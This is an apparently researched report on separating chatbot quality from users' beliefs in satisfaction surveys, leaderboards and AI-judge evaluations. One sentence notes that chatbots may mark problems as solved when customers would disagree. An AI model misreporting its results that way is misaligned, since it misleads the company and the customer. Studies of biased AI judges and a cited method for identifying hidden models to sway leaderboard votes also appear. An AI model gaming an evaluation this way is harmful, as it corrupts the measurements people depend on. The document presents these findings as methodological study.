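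| Luo and colleagues, sales calls | Yes | Purchases | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues, calls to drivers | Yes | Responses to calls | Yes |
| *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* | Yes | Tone of customers' messages | No |
| Gradient Labs, vendor's scores | Yes | Satisfaction | No |
| *Is This Book AI-Generated?* | Yes | Star ratings and comments | No |
| Becker and colleagues, software tasks | Yes | Time, perceived and measured | No |

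None of these studies randomly varied whether people with real problems believed they were dealing with an AI and also measured their satisfaction, though Castelo and colleagues come closest. The size of the label effect in a real survey therefore still has to be inferred. For written replies that people would otherwise assume a human wrote, the 0.13 points reported by Cavalier and colleagues is a reasonable first guess. A new label should change little when everyone already knows they are using a chatbot, because their ratings already reflect that belief.

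### When the respondents change and the system doesn't

A score can also change because different people answer the survey. If users who trust AI give a chatbot 4.2 on average and users who distrust AI give it 3.7, the overall score rises when a larger share of the responses comes from users who trust AI.

Average with 30% distrustful respondents = 0.7 × 4.2 + 0.3 × 3.7 = 4.05

Average with 50% distrustful respondents = 0.5 × 4.2 + 0.5 × 3.7 = 3.95

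When the share of distrustful users rises from 30% to 50%, the average score falls by 0.1, because distrustful users rate the system 0.5 lower than trusting users do (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). That drop is almost as large as the label effect in the study of patient messages. If 85% of trusting users and 65% of distrustful users are satisfied, the same shift lowers CSAT from 79% to 75%.

The mix of respondents can change even if the mix of users doesn't. Imagine that 700 of 1,000 users trust AI and 300 don't, and that 5% of each group answer the survey. The company gets 35 responses from trusting users and 15 from distrustful ones, so 30% of respondents are distrustful. The next month, a news story about a chatbot's mistakes makes distrustful users more eager to complain, and 7% of them answer, while only 3% of trusting users do. Each group now provides 21 responses, so half of respondents are distrustful.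 If distrustful users' ratings are half a point lower on average, the overall average falls by 0.1, and the company can learn little about the cause from the drop in responses from 50 to 42.

A low response rate leaves more room for this kind of error:

Respondents' average − all users' average = share who don't answer × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

If the people who answer a survey would rate a system 0.3 points higher than the people who don't, the survey overstates the average rating by about 0.13 at the 57.9% response rate in Cavalier and colleagues' survey. It overstates the average by about 0.29 at a response rate of 2%, roughly what METR got from the people it emailed. Response rates for thumbs-up buttons can be even lower, as in Cider Chat, where the rate was 0.6% of turns.

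A company may know who its non-respondents are, even though it usually doesn't know what they would have said. Cavalier and colleagues had records for the whole committee, which showed that the people who answered were older (a median age of 57, against 53) and more likely to have a degree (80.5% against 72.5%, among those whose education was known). Age and education didn't significantly change the effect of the label in their data, so this imbalance may not have mattered much. A difference in what people thought about AI would matter most, but they had no record of this for non-respondents.

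Some dissatisfied people leave before anyone can survey them. Suppose a chatbot calls 100 people without disclosing what it is. Forty of them dislike bots and would rate it 3 if they realised it was one, and the other 60 would rate it 4.2. If all 100 work it out during the call and stay to the end, the average rating is 3.72. If the chatbot instead identifies itself at the start and 30 of the 40 hang up, the remaining 70 give an average of 4.03. Disclosure could therefore reduce responses, as it did among the truck drivers in Xu and colleagues' study, and still raise the average satisfaction score.

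Companies can also bring distrustful users back into the survey by removing the option to speak to a person. When customers have that option, those who distrust AI will mostly take it, and the chatbot's ratings will come from people who like it. Without it, everyone rates the chatbot, and its score will probably fall even though it works as before. Many people would object to losing the option. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, 87% said that companies using generative AI for customer service must provide access to a human agent.

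Someone can be happy with a chatbot and still want a person available when it fails, so the 87% doesn't measure distrust. Gartner also found that customers were becoming more comfortable using AI to solve service problems, which would raise scores over time. If the distrustful share of respondents fell from 50% back to 30% over two years, the average in the example would rise by 0.1, and a company could report higher satisfaction without having changed its chatbot.

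## Blind votes and automated raters

When a company can't tell whether a score reflects its chatbot or its customers' opinions of AI, it can try to keep those opinions out of the ratings by hiding the model's name from raters or having an AI model do the rating.

### How an anonymous leaderboard works

Chatbot Arena, also called LM Arena, is the best-known public ranking based on blind votes. A visitor types a question, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and only then sees which models wrote them. The site converts the votes into scores with a formula similar to the one for chess ratings:

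P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' scores. Ignoring ties, models with equal scores should each win half of the votes between them, and a model 100 points ahead should win 64%.

Hiding the models' names keeps their reputations from affecting the vote, because someone who has read that a new model is brilliant can't tell which answer it wrote. General attitudes to AI should also matter much less than in a survey, because voters know that AI wrote both answers. A voter who distrusts AI might rate both answers low, but still has to say which is better.

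### Whether expectations contaminate the votes

Morabito and colleagues, who gave people false descriptions of chatbots, write that the preference data behind public leaderboards measure "expectation management at least as much as the model itself". But their participants read a model's name and supposed abilities before using it, whereas Arena voters see no name until they have voted. Participants also rated one model by itself, while Arena voters choose between two.

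In their discussion, which is more cautious than the abstract, Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity or measuring users' expectations. They note that hiding it helps only if users can't guess it from the answers. Their experiment suggests more clearly that leaderboards affect ratings of named models than that those ratings affect leaderboards, because the reasoning and creativity scores in its model descriptions came from Arena rankings.

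The objection therefore depends on how often voters recognise a model and how much this changes their votes. Suppose two models are equally good, but one voter in ten recognises the first and always votes for it. It wins 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% = 55% of the votes and leads by 35 rating points. If recognising the model only raises those voters' chance of choosing it from 50% to 60%, it wins 51% and leads by 7 points.

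### Recognising a model from its answers

The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that researchers identified 64 unreleased models from ten companies with questions such as "Who are you?". The Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so honest voters who ask this do little harm. But a voter could get around the filter by asking for the name in encoded form, according to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025).

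People who want to cheat also have subtler methods. *Forty Questions* (2026) reports a scoring method that identified ten out of ten code-named models from one-word answers to more than 90 questions, and eight out of ten from answers to 20. Ordinary voters ask about whatever interests them, so they could recognise a model only by its style.

Chatbots have recognisable styles. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a program on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots. The program then identified the source of 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% by chance. With a different set of four models, limiting answers to 100 words reduced accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.0%. The program was less accurate at distinguishing four sizes of the same model, identifying 59.8% of answers correctly, compared with 25% by chance.

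People do much worse. When the researchers themselves tried to tell just two models apart, they were right only 60% to 70% of the time, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU study shows large language models have distinctive styles*. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so if they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, being right 65% of the time means they knew it 30% of the time. Arena voters face a harder task because they could be looking at any of many models.

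In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found that 1,054 people could not reliably distinguish AI-written news from human-written news. Identifying which AI wrote a text should be harder still, although a chatbot's layout and stock phrases may reveal more about its source than a news article does. But some voters use one chatbot every day, and the Arena gives regular voters practice by naming both models after each vote.

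None of these studies measured how often real voters recognise a model. The Arena could find out by asking some voters to guess the models before it reveals their names.

Wrong guesses about which model wrote a text could also affect votes. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked AI models to name the source of various texts. The three most accurate models each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude. If human voters make the same mistake, Kimi could benefit from Claude's reputation even when both names are hidden.

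Reputation probably has a small effect on blind votes. Even if 30% of voters recognised one of two equally good models, and this raised their chance of choosing it by ten percentage points, it would lead by only 21 rating points. That could change the order of two closely rated models, but it wouldn't put a weak model above a much stronger one. Careless voting may be a bigger problem. In a simulation in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), making 10% of votes careless moved two of three models by five places.

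### Human and AI judges given the same labels

Developers often replace voters with an *AI judge*, a language model that scores answers or picks the better one. This is cheap and fast, and recent bad experiences with the product don't affect the ratings. But including an answer's author in the prompt may affect them.

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, gave the same test to 556 people and 13 AI models. They took 30 passages in English translation from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Participants then chose which version matched the intended style better. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw true labels and some saw the labels swapped.

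| Share choosing GPT-4's version | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the true labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI models' choices by 34.3. All 13 models shifted more than people did on average. Inattention among the people can't easily explain the gap, because even if only half of them had noticed the labels, the shift among those who did would have been about 27 points, still less than the models' shift.

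The human label named Queneau, so respect for a famous author may explain part of the 13.7-point shift among people. Haverals and Martin repeated the test on AI models with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found a similar effect, but they did not repeat it with people.

One of the 30 styles was a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, in this case "e". GPT-4's attempt contained nine e's. AI judges chose it in 11 of 38 trials when it was correctly labeled as AI-written, and in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as human-written. One AI judge praised it for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". People chose it less often under the human label, in 6 of 33 trials compared with 12 of 31 under the AI label. Language models are often bad at tasks involving individual letters, so the AI judges may have relied on the label because they couldn't check the text. This would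 fit the earlier argument that a label should matter most for qualities a rater can't verify.

AI judges aren't always much more sensitive than people. Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, had 1,970 people and two AI models rate the same human-written news article. A note saying that AI tools had helped the author lowered the two models' ratings by 0.11 and 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, and people's ratings by less than 0.15. The note was much weaker than an "AI-generated" label. Participants also rated one article instead of choosing between two, and choices tend to magnify small preferences, as they did in Zhu and colleagues' experiment with swapped labels.

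### False model names

Labels that name a particular model can also change an AI judge's choice. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each wrote a blog post on each of ten topics, then judged all the posts. Claude chose its own posts as the best 46.7% of the time without labels, 60% when they carried its own name and 18.5% when they carried Gemini's. Across all the comparisons, false names moved votes by up to 50 percentage points and quality ratings by up to 12. These are the largest of many differences in a study with only 30 posts, so typical effects are probably smaller.

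*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that a version of ChatGPT rated a proposed security technology 5.74 on average when the description said GPT powered it and 5.62 when it said Gemini did. The gap is only 0.12 points, but it equals 0.74 standard deviations because the model gave nearly the same rating every time. A gap of 0.74 standard deviations would be large in a human study, so comparing AI judges with people in standard deviations can be misleading.

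A model's name carries its reputation, so these studies can't show whether judges favour themselves or the most highly regarded models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used labels that didn't name any model. Ten AI judges rated sets of story ingredients, such as events and characters, that AI models had picked from a list. The label "your own selection" raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with "another language model", whether or not the label was true. Who had actually made the selection had almost no effect, but the researchers had chosen pairs of selections that each judge had scored about equally without labels.

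### When true names make little difference

The medical study by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, seems to contradict these results. Eight AI models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. The researchers measured self-preference by comparing ranks for the same answer:

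Self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

Self-preference is the number of places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. The average was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. On a sample of 200 questions, showing the models' true names reduced self-preference from 1.24 to 1.15 places.

Saraf and colleagues' results are closer to Ansari and colleagues' than they look. On average, Saraf and colleagues' three judges gave their own posts 47% of their votes without names and 39% with true names, mainly because Gemini voted for its own posts less often. The largest changes came from false names, which Ansari and colleagues didn't test.

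Their measure also can't detect the effect of a reputation that all judges share. If seeing Claude's name makes every judge, including Claude, rank Claude's answer half a place higher, both terms in the formula fall by 0.5 and measured self-preference stays the same. The study therefore provides good evidence that hiding names doesn't remove self-preference, but little evidence that names don't affect rankings.

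The label "your own selection" raised scores in the study by Chae and colleagues, while true model names slightly reduced self-preference. Perhaps this is because the label is unambiguous, whereas a model may not connect the name of a recent version with itself. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

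But the best models in that study named the right company for about 98% of texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so removing names may not blind a current AI judge. A judge that can identify a source when asked may not use that ability when ranking, and Ansari and colleagues had told their judges not to try. A judge could also favour its own answers only because they match its criteria for good writing. In Chae and colleagues' blind test, where there was no prose to recognise, self-preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that mostly used two neighbouring points on each rating scale.

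### What bias means for an AI judge

A label may lower a customer's rating by making the customer's experience worse. It can't affect an AI judge in this way, because the judge only reads a record of a service that someone else received. Bias in an AI judge just means that its verdict depends on something the organisation wanted to exclude.

The judge may be treating the label as evidence, using associations from its training data. Haverals and Martin suggest that models have seen mentions of AI-written work alongside criticism of it, and that training on human preferences teaches models to defer to people, but they tested neither explanation. The prompt's wording may also suggest which answer is expected, much as an experiment's instructions can suggest to participants what the researchers hope to find.

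An AI judge's bias is easier to measure than a person's, because the judge can assess the same text twice with no memory of its first answer. Haverals and Martin tested 14 models this way in a second experiment. Swapping the labels changed the judge's choice in 32.5% of 5,846 pairs of judgements. An organisation that finds such an effect can delete the label from the prompt.

These experiments are useful to anyone who relies on AI judges, but they don't measure how much a label affects users' satisfaction. A 34-point shift among AI models doesn't imply any particular shift among a bank's customers, who have money at stake and may resent the bank for replacing its staff. Running one model a thousand times also isn't like surveying a thousand customers, because the runs share the same training.

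### What each method removes and loses

| | Removes | Leaves | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind vote between two answers | Most of the effect of reputation | Recognition from style, voters' tastes, careless votes | The effects of price, reliability and long use |
| AI judge without names | Users' own beliefs and moods | Self-preference and a taste for long answers | Users' experience of the service |

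The preference for long answers can be strong. In Ansari and colleagues' study, an answer twice as long ranked about 1.3 places higher out of eight. Some of the longer answers may have been better, but doctors hadn't finished checking the rankings.

A blind voter usually judges an answer within minutes. Someone who asks about a tax refund can tell which of two replies is clearer, but not which one will get the refund paid. Someone who has used an assistant for six months knows how often its advice worked and how much time they spent correcting it. But they also chose the product by name and see that name every day, so a system's most experienced users are the hardest to blind.

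## Measuring quality and belief separately

Researchers can vary what people believe about a system, instead of hiding what it is, and see how much the ratings change. If they can't vary the belief, they can measure it and adjust for it. Adjustment takes less work, but it relies on assumptions that are hard to check.

### Varying the system and its description

Suppose a company is about to replace the model behind its chatbot. It wants to know how much of any rise in satisfaction will come from better answers and how much from the announcement. It recruits 400 volunteers and splits them at random into four groups of 100. Two groups use the old model and two use the new one. In each pair, the company tells one group that it has the old model and the other that it has the new one.

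| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Described as the old model | Described as the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| New model | 3.8 | 4.3 |

The new model scores 0.2 higher than the old one under the old description and 0.4 higher under the new description, so the average source effect is 0.3. Describing a model as new adds 0.3 to the old model's rating and 0.5 to the new model's, so the average label effect is 0.4. Statisticians call these averages *main effects*. The interaction is the difference between the two source effects, 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Perhaps the interaction arises because people who expect a better model ask harder questions, which only the new model can answer.

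In an ordinary launch, a company would compare only 3.6 with 4.3. The 0.7 gap is the sum of the two main effects, so crediting all of it to the new model would make the model's average effect look more than twice as large as it is.

The interaction is the hardest of the three to measure. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.2 on either side of each main effect, but about 0.4 on either side of the interaction. The estimated interaction is 0.2, so the true interaction could easily be zero. Measuring it as precisely as the main effects would take 1,600 volunteers.

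Some volunteers won't believe the description. The company can keep them in the analysis and divide the label effect by the difference between the two groups in the share of people who think they have the new model. If the label effect is 0.4, and 90% of people who read the new description think they have the new model, compared with 10% of people who read the old one, the effect of the belief is 0.4 ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5. This assumes that the description affects ratings only by changing which model people think they are using.

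Drug researchers call this crossed design the *balanced placebo design*. According to *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* (Enck, Klosterhalfen and Zipfel, 2011), they have used it mainly for everyday drugs such as alcohol, caffeine and nicotine. In the early 1970s, most experts thought that alcoholics lost control of their drinking because of a physical reaction to alcohol. Marlatt and colleagues tested this in a 1973 experiment, described in *Loss of Control Drinking In Alcoholics* (Miller, 1995). They gave people either vodka and tonic or tonic alone, and varied what people thought was in the glass. Both alcoholics and social drinkers drank more when they thought they were drinking vodka, whatever the glass contained.

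The design requires researchers to lie to half of the participants. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, reject some researchers' argument that this is no worse than an ordinary placebo trial, because people in an ordinary trial know that they may get either treatment. Researchers in such a trial withhold information from participants but tell them nothing false.

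A study can lie less by leaving out a group. For ethical reasons, *The effect of alcohol and placebo on post-error adjustments* had no group that drank alcohol while believing their drink was alcohol-free. The paper argues that the other groups are enough to separate alcohol's physical effects from its psychological ones, but this is true only if the two don't interact. If the company left out the volunteers who used the new model under the old description, it would find a source effect of 0.4 and a label effect of 0.3. It couldn't discover that the source effect was only 0.2 among people who thought they had the old model.

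Participants may also become suspicious. Enck and colleagues warn that sceptical volunteers, especially medical students, may wonder why a researcher is telling them which drug they are about to get. AI researchers have an advantage here because people expect to read about a product before they use it. But a chatbot, unlike a drug, may reveal which model it is if someone asks.

### Comparing a real system with a sham one

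When a system works in the background, researchers can use a sham system as the control, like a placebo in a drug trial, and describe both systems in the same words.

Suppose a company tests an AI that sorts its support staff's messages by urgency, and asks staff to rate how well they are keeping up. The average rating is 3.2 without the AI, 3.7 with a sham that leaves the messages in their original order, and 3.9 with the real system. Without the sham, the company would attribute the whole gain of 0.7 to the AI's sorting. With it, the company can attribute 0.5 of the gain to telling staff that an AI sorts their messages, and 0.2 to the sorting itself.

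The 0.2 applies only to people who believe they have AI help. Staff who didn't know about the sorting might benefit more or less from it, and this comparison doesn't measure that. The comparison also fails if staff notice that urgent messages are still at the bottom of the list, because the two groups then no longer believe the same thing. A sham would be unacceptable where relying on it could harm people, as it could if the messages came from patients.

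*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving the control group a placeholder interface, with the same layout but the AI features turned off. This keeps researchers from mistaking the effect of a better layout for the effect of better AI. But people who can see that the AI is off will probably expect less, so a placeholder doesn't equalise expectations unless researchers also describe the placeholder as working.

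Shams don't work for chatbots, because chatbots have to produce replies. Von Felten and colleagues mention *active controls* as an alternative to placebos. For a chatbot, the active control could be an older model that researchers describe in the same words as the new one. Comparing the two shows what the new model adds over the old one, but not what either adds over having no chatbot.

Researchers can also hide the real treatment instead of faking it. Enck and colleagues describe experiments in which patients agreed to receive a drug without knowing when. Some drugs that doctors commonly considered painkillers had no effect when patients didn't know they were getting them. The company could similarly tell staff that the sorting will start sometime this month, then turn it on for each person on a random day. If ratings rise from that day, the sorting is the likely cause. The company could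 announce the change a week later and see how much the announcement adds to the ratings. This method requires no lies, but it works only for features people don't notice.

### Adjusting for expectations

When customers choose their own product, a company can ask what they expect before they use it and include the answer in a regression:

S = β₀ + β₁M + β₂E + error

S is the satisfaction rating, and E is the rating the customer expected to give. M is 1 for chatbot A and 0 for chatbot B. β₂ is how much the satisfaction rating rises with each extra point of expected rating, and β₁ is the difference in satisfaction rating between the chatbots among customers who expected to give the same rating.

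For example, suppose chatbot A averages 4.1 and chatbot B 3.8. A is the better-known brand, and its customers expected 4.2 on average, while B's expected 3.4. If β₂ is 0.4, then:

β₁ = (4.1 − 3.8) − 0.4 × (4.2 − 3.4) = 0.3 − 0.32 = −0.02

On these figures, A's lead comes entirely from its customers' higher expectations. The calculation assumes that each point of expectation changes ratings by the same amount for both chatbots and at every level of expectation. That assumption would be wrong if, for instance, moderately high expectations raised ratings but very high ones led to disappointment.

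The adjustment works only if the company asks about trust before the conversation. Suppose that two groups begin with the same expectations, but A is better, so its users finish with ratings 0.8 points higher and trust 0.6 points higher. If the company asks about trust only afterwards, and each point of trust goes with 0.7 points of rating, the adjusted difference is 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.38. The adjustment has removed more than half of a real difference in quality, because the higher quality caused the higher trust. Patients' guesses at the end of a trial have the same problem, which is why the early question in one of Fassi and colleagues' datasets was valuable. Morabito and colleagues suggest adding a short questionnaire about expectations "alongside a rating", but users would have to answer it before the conversation.

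Expectations can partly reflect quality even when customers state them beforehand. A's customers may have expected 4.2 because A had served them well for a year. Adjusting for those expectations then removes some or all of a lead that A earned. The regression gives −0.02 whether A's reputation comes from advertising or from good service.

The company could question only new customers, before their first conversation, but they may have heard about A from friends it helped. It could also ask about trust in AI generally, which depends less on any one product. That would remove little of A's earned reputation, but it would also miss most of the effect of A's advertising.

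Random error in the answers causes the opposite problem. If only 60% of the variation in the answers within each group reflects real differences in expectations, the estimated β₂ falls from 0.4 to 0.24. The adjustment then removes 0.19 points instead of 0.32, and A appears to lead by 0.11 even though the two chatbots are about equally good. Adjustment can therefore remove too much or too little, and readers can't tell which from the result.

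Asking users what they expect may also change their ratings, since someone who has just predicted a four may want to be consistent. A company can check this by asking only a random half of its users and comparing the two halves' ratings.

These problems are all less serious when the company assigns customers to chatbots at random. The two groups should then have had about the same expectations before the assignment, so adjusting for those expectations mainly makes the estimate more precise.

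### When people guess what they are using

Some trials check whether blinding has worked by asking participants to guess which treatment they had. *Effects of psilocybin microdosing on awe and aesthetic experiences* tested very small doses of a psychedelic drug. After the first round, 20 of 30 people guessed correctly whether they had taken the drug or a placebo, and after the second, 23 did. Excluding people who answered "maybe", 80% were right the first time and 85% the second.

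Few trials report participants' guesses about which treatment they received. *The difference between 'placebo group' and 'placebo control'* (Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues, 2023) cites reviews of pain and psychiatric research in which only 2% to 7% of trials did so. Blinding had failed in about half of the trials that checked. If people expect a drug to help and most of them guess their treatment correctly, the drug group gets most of the benefit of that expectation, and the drug looks more effective than it is.

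Szigeti and colleagues propose a correction that estimates what the treatment effect would have been if only half the participants had guessed their treatment correctly, as they would by chance. They sort participants into four groups by actual treatment and guess, and fit a smooth curve to the scores in each group. They then draw random scores from the curves, taking half from the groups that guessed correctly and half from those that didn't, and calculate the effect. They repeat this 100 times and average the results.

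The same method could apply to a test in which 100 people each use either an old or a new model without being told which, then guess which one they used.

| Actual model | Guess | People | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 35 | 3.5 |
| Old | New | 15 | 4.1 |
| New | Old | 15 | 3.7 |
| New | New | 35 | 4.3 |

Seventy people correctly guessed which model they had. The new model averages (15 × 3.7 + 35 × 4.3) ÷ 50 = 4.12 and the old one 3.68, so the new model leads by 0.44. To reflect a correct-guess rate of 50%, the four groups should count equally. The averages then become (3.7 + 4.3) ÷ 2 = 4.0 and (3.5 + 4.1) ÷ 2 = 3.8, and the lead falls to 0.2. The other 0.24 came from people guessing "new" more often when they had the new model.

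Szigeti and colleagues tested the method on simulated trials with 230 patients, 70% of whom guessed their treatment correctly. When the drug had no effect but patients expected it to help, an ordinary analysis found a significant benefit in 78% of trials, while the adjusted analysis found one in 3%. When the drug had a true effect of 3 points, the ordinary estimate averaged 5.69 and the adjusted estimate averaged 3.04.

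They also reanalysed a real trial of microdosing, in which 72% of participants' guesses about what they had taken were correct. Before adjustment for these guesses, five self-reported outcomes, including mood and creativity, were significantly better with the drug. After adjustment, only energy was still significantly better, and the effect on it was about 40% smaller. Scores on computerised tests of thinking showed no effect of the drug before or after adjustment.

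The simulations assumed that a patient's guess affects the outcome and not the reverse. If people guess "new" because the answers were good, the adjustment removes a real effect. Suppose that everyone who gets good answers gives a 4.5 and guesses "new", and everyone else gives a 3.5 and guesses "old". The new model gives good answers to 35 of its 50 users, and the old one to 15 of 50. The true averages are 4.2 and 3.8, so the new model is 0.4 better. But counting the four groups equally gives both models an average of 4.0. The correct-guess rate is 70% in this example too, so the rate alone doesn't show whether the adjustment is appropriate.

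When Szigeti and colleagues asked participants what their guesses were based on, 55% said their main clue was bodily or perceptual sensations and only 23% said mental benefits, which supports using the adjustment in that trial. People can recognize a drug by its side effects even if it doesn't work, just as they can recognize a model by its layout and stock phrases even if it is no better than another. But the quality of the answers is an obvious clue to which of two models is newer, so the adjustment is riskier for AI. Researchers could ask users to guess after the first reply and to say what prompted the guess, although people don't always know.

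The method also treats someone who is certain the same as someone who is guessing at random. Szigeti and colleagues assume in their simulations that the effects of treatment and expectation simply add up. The method needs a fairly large sample as well. If ratings within each of the four groups have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted lead of 0.2 runs from about −0.23 to 0.63.

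### Getting more from ordinary surveys

A company that only runs surveys can still link each rating to what happened in the conversation. Suppose it asked users at signup whether they trusted AI, and its chatbot later solved 75% of problems for both trusting and distrustful users.

| Average rating | Problem solved | Problem not solved | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting users | 4.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
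| Distrustful users | 4.1 | 2.5 | 3.7 |

The chatbot solved problems as often for distrustful users as for others, so its success rate can't explain the half-point gap in ratings. Distrustful users gave lower ratings after both successes and failures, and the gap was larger after failures. They may still have had harder problems or waited longer for an answer.

Company records can be misleading too. A customer who gives up doesn't contact the company again, so a low rate of repeat contact may look like success. A chatbot may also mark a problem as solved when the customer would disagree. It would help to have people check a sample of conversations for errors. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends removing identifying information, shuffling the order and using graders who have no other role in the study.

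If the company reports scores separately for trusting and distrustful users, it can see when the overall score has fallen only because the mix of respondents changed. It can correct for this by weighting each response:

Weight = group's share of all users ÷ group's share of respondents

If 70% of users trust AI but only 21 of 42 respondents do, each trusting respondent gets a weight of 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4 and each distrustful one 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Weighting raises the average rating from 3.95 to 4.05, the average a representative sample would have given. Unequal weights make the result less precise, so these 42 responses give about the same precision as 36 equally weighted ones.

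Weighting doesn't help if the distrustful users who respond are angrier than the distrustful users who don't. It can also hide a real decline. If the chatbot gets worse and some trusting users become distrustful, weighting by current attitudes to match the old mix would cancel out part of the fall in ratings. The weights should therefore be based on the attitudes users had when they signed up.

Distrustful users may also give lower marks to everything. To check, the company could ask everyone to rate the same description of a service that doesn't involve AI, such as a parcel that arrived a day late. If distrustful users rate it 0.2 points lower than other users do, harsher marking probably explains about 0.2 points of the half-point gap.

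With a longer questionnaire, the company can also test for *measurement invariance*, which means that the questions work the same way in both groups. The usual model for the answer to question i is:

Answer to question i = τᵢ + λᵢ × satisfaction + error

Here τᵢ is the average answer when satisfaction is zero on the model's scale, and λᵢ is how much the answer rises with satisfaction. Both must be the same for trusting and distrustful users before their average scores are comparable. Suppose distrustful users rate their agreement with "I could rely on the replies" 0.6 points lower than equally satisfied trusting users do. If the questionnaire has three other questions that work the same way for both groups, distrustful users' average score will be 0.15 points too low. The company can drop the question or allow its τ to differ between the groups.

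A single CSAT question isn't enough for this test. The test also can't detect a bias that affects every question in proportion to how strongly it measures satisfaction, because such a bias looks exactly like lower satisfaction.

### What companies can still vary under disclosure law

The crossed design is strongest when researchers can describe AI as human and humans as AI, but companies in the European Union generally can't do this to their customers. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A later deadline of 2 December 2026, which has also passed, covered only machine-readable marks on the output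 of systems already on the market.

In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2026) says people must get the notice by their first interaction. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". The exception for obvious cases is narrow and doesn't cover helpdesk chatbots whose replies customers might mistake for a person's. Describing human staff as AI, or an old model as a new one, could also break consumer law, which prohibits misleading claims about a product's main characteristics.

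Scientists have more freedom because the Act doesn't cover systems they develop and put into service solely for scientific research. The guidelines give the example of a study of whether people can tell a talking AI from a human. The exclusion ends if the same system also serves customers. A separate exclusion for testing before launch doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

To deceive volunteers ethically, Miller and colleagues recommend *authorised deception*, in which researchers tell volunteers beforehand that they have misdescribed part of the study, but not which part. The warning might make volunteers suspicious. In one experiment that Miller and colleagues describe, students expected electric shocks that never came. Those who had heard that psychologists occasionally deceive people were just as anxious as those who hadn't, but this warning was weaker than the one used in authorised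 deception. Enck and colleagues cite a later pain experiment in which authorised deception didn't distort the results.

A company can still randomise many things without lying to anyone.

| What varies | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Old or new model behind the same AI notice | The source effect between models |
| Wording | "You are chatting with an AI system" or "This is an AI system trained on our help pages" | The effect of the extra detail |
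| Timing | An extra reminder about the AI just before or just after the survey | Whether thinking about AI changes the answers |
| Claims | "Solves four in five problems" or "Passes one problem in five to our staff" | The effect of higher or lower expectations |

The reminder before the survey comes after the conversation, so if it lowers ratings, it has changed how customers judge the conversation or how they answer the survey. The reminder may have little effect, because every customer would already have seen the required notice at the start.

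True claims usually change expectations less than false ones could, so the company should measure how much expectations change. Suppose the claim "Solves four in five problems" raises expected ratings by 0.3 points and final ratings by 0.06. Each extra point of expected rating then raises the final rating by 0.06 ÷ 0.3 = 0.2 points. This assumes that the claims affect ratings only through expectations, which may be wrong if customers who read that staff handle some problems also ask for a person sooner. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the company would need about 4,400 responses for each claim to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.06.

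The company can also test each model with each claim, as long as both claims are true of both models. This gives four groups without deceiving any customers, and lets the company estimate the effect of the model, the effect of the claim and their interaction. This design can't show how customers would have rated the chatbot if they had thought it was a person.

Testing replies that staff send would come closer to answering that question. The guidelines don't require a notice when the customer's main contact is a person who properly reviews an AI-written reply before sending it. A company could therefore give staff AI drafts for a random half of their messages and compare customers' ratings. In both cases, customers would correctly believe they were dealing with a person. But staff will correct the worst drafts, so the comparison measures AI with human review. It wouldn't be lawful to let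 the AI send replies that staff merely had the option of checking.
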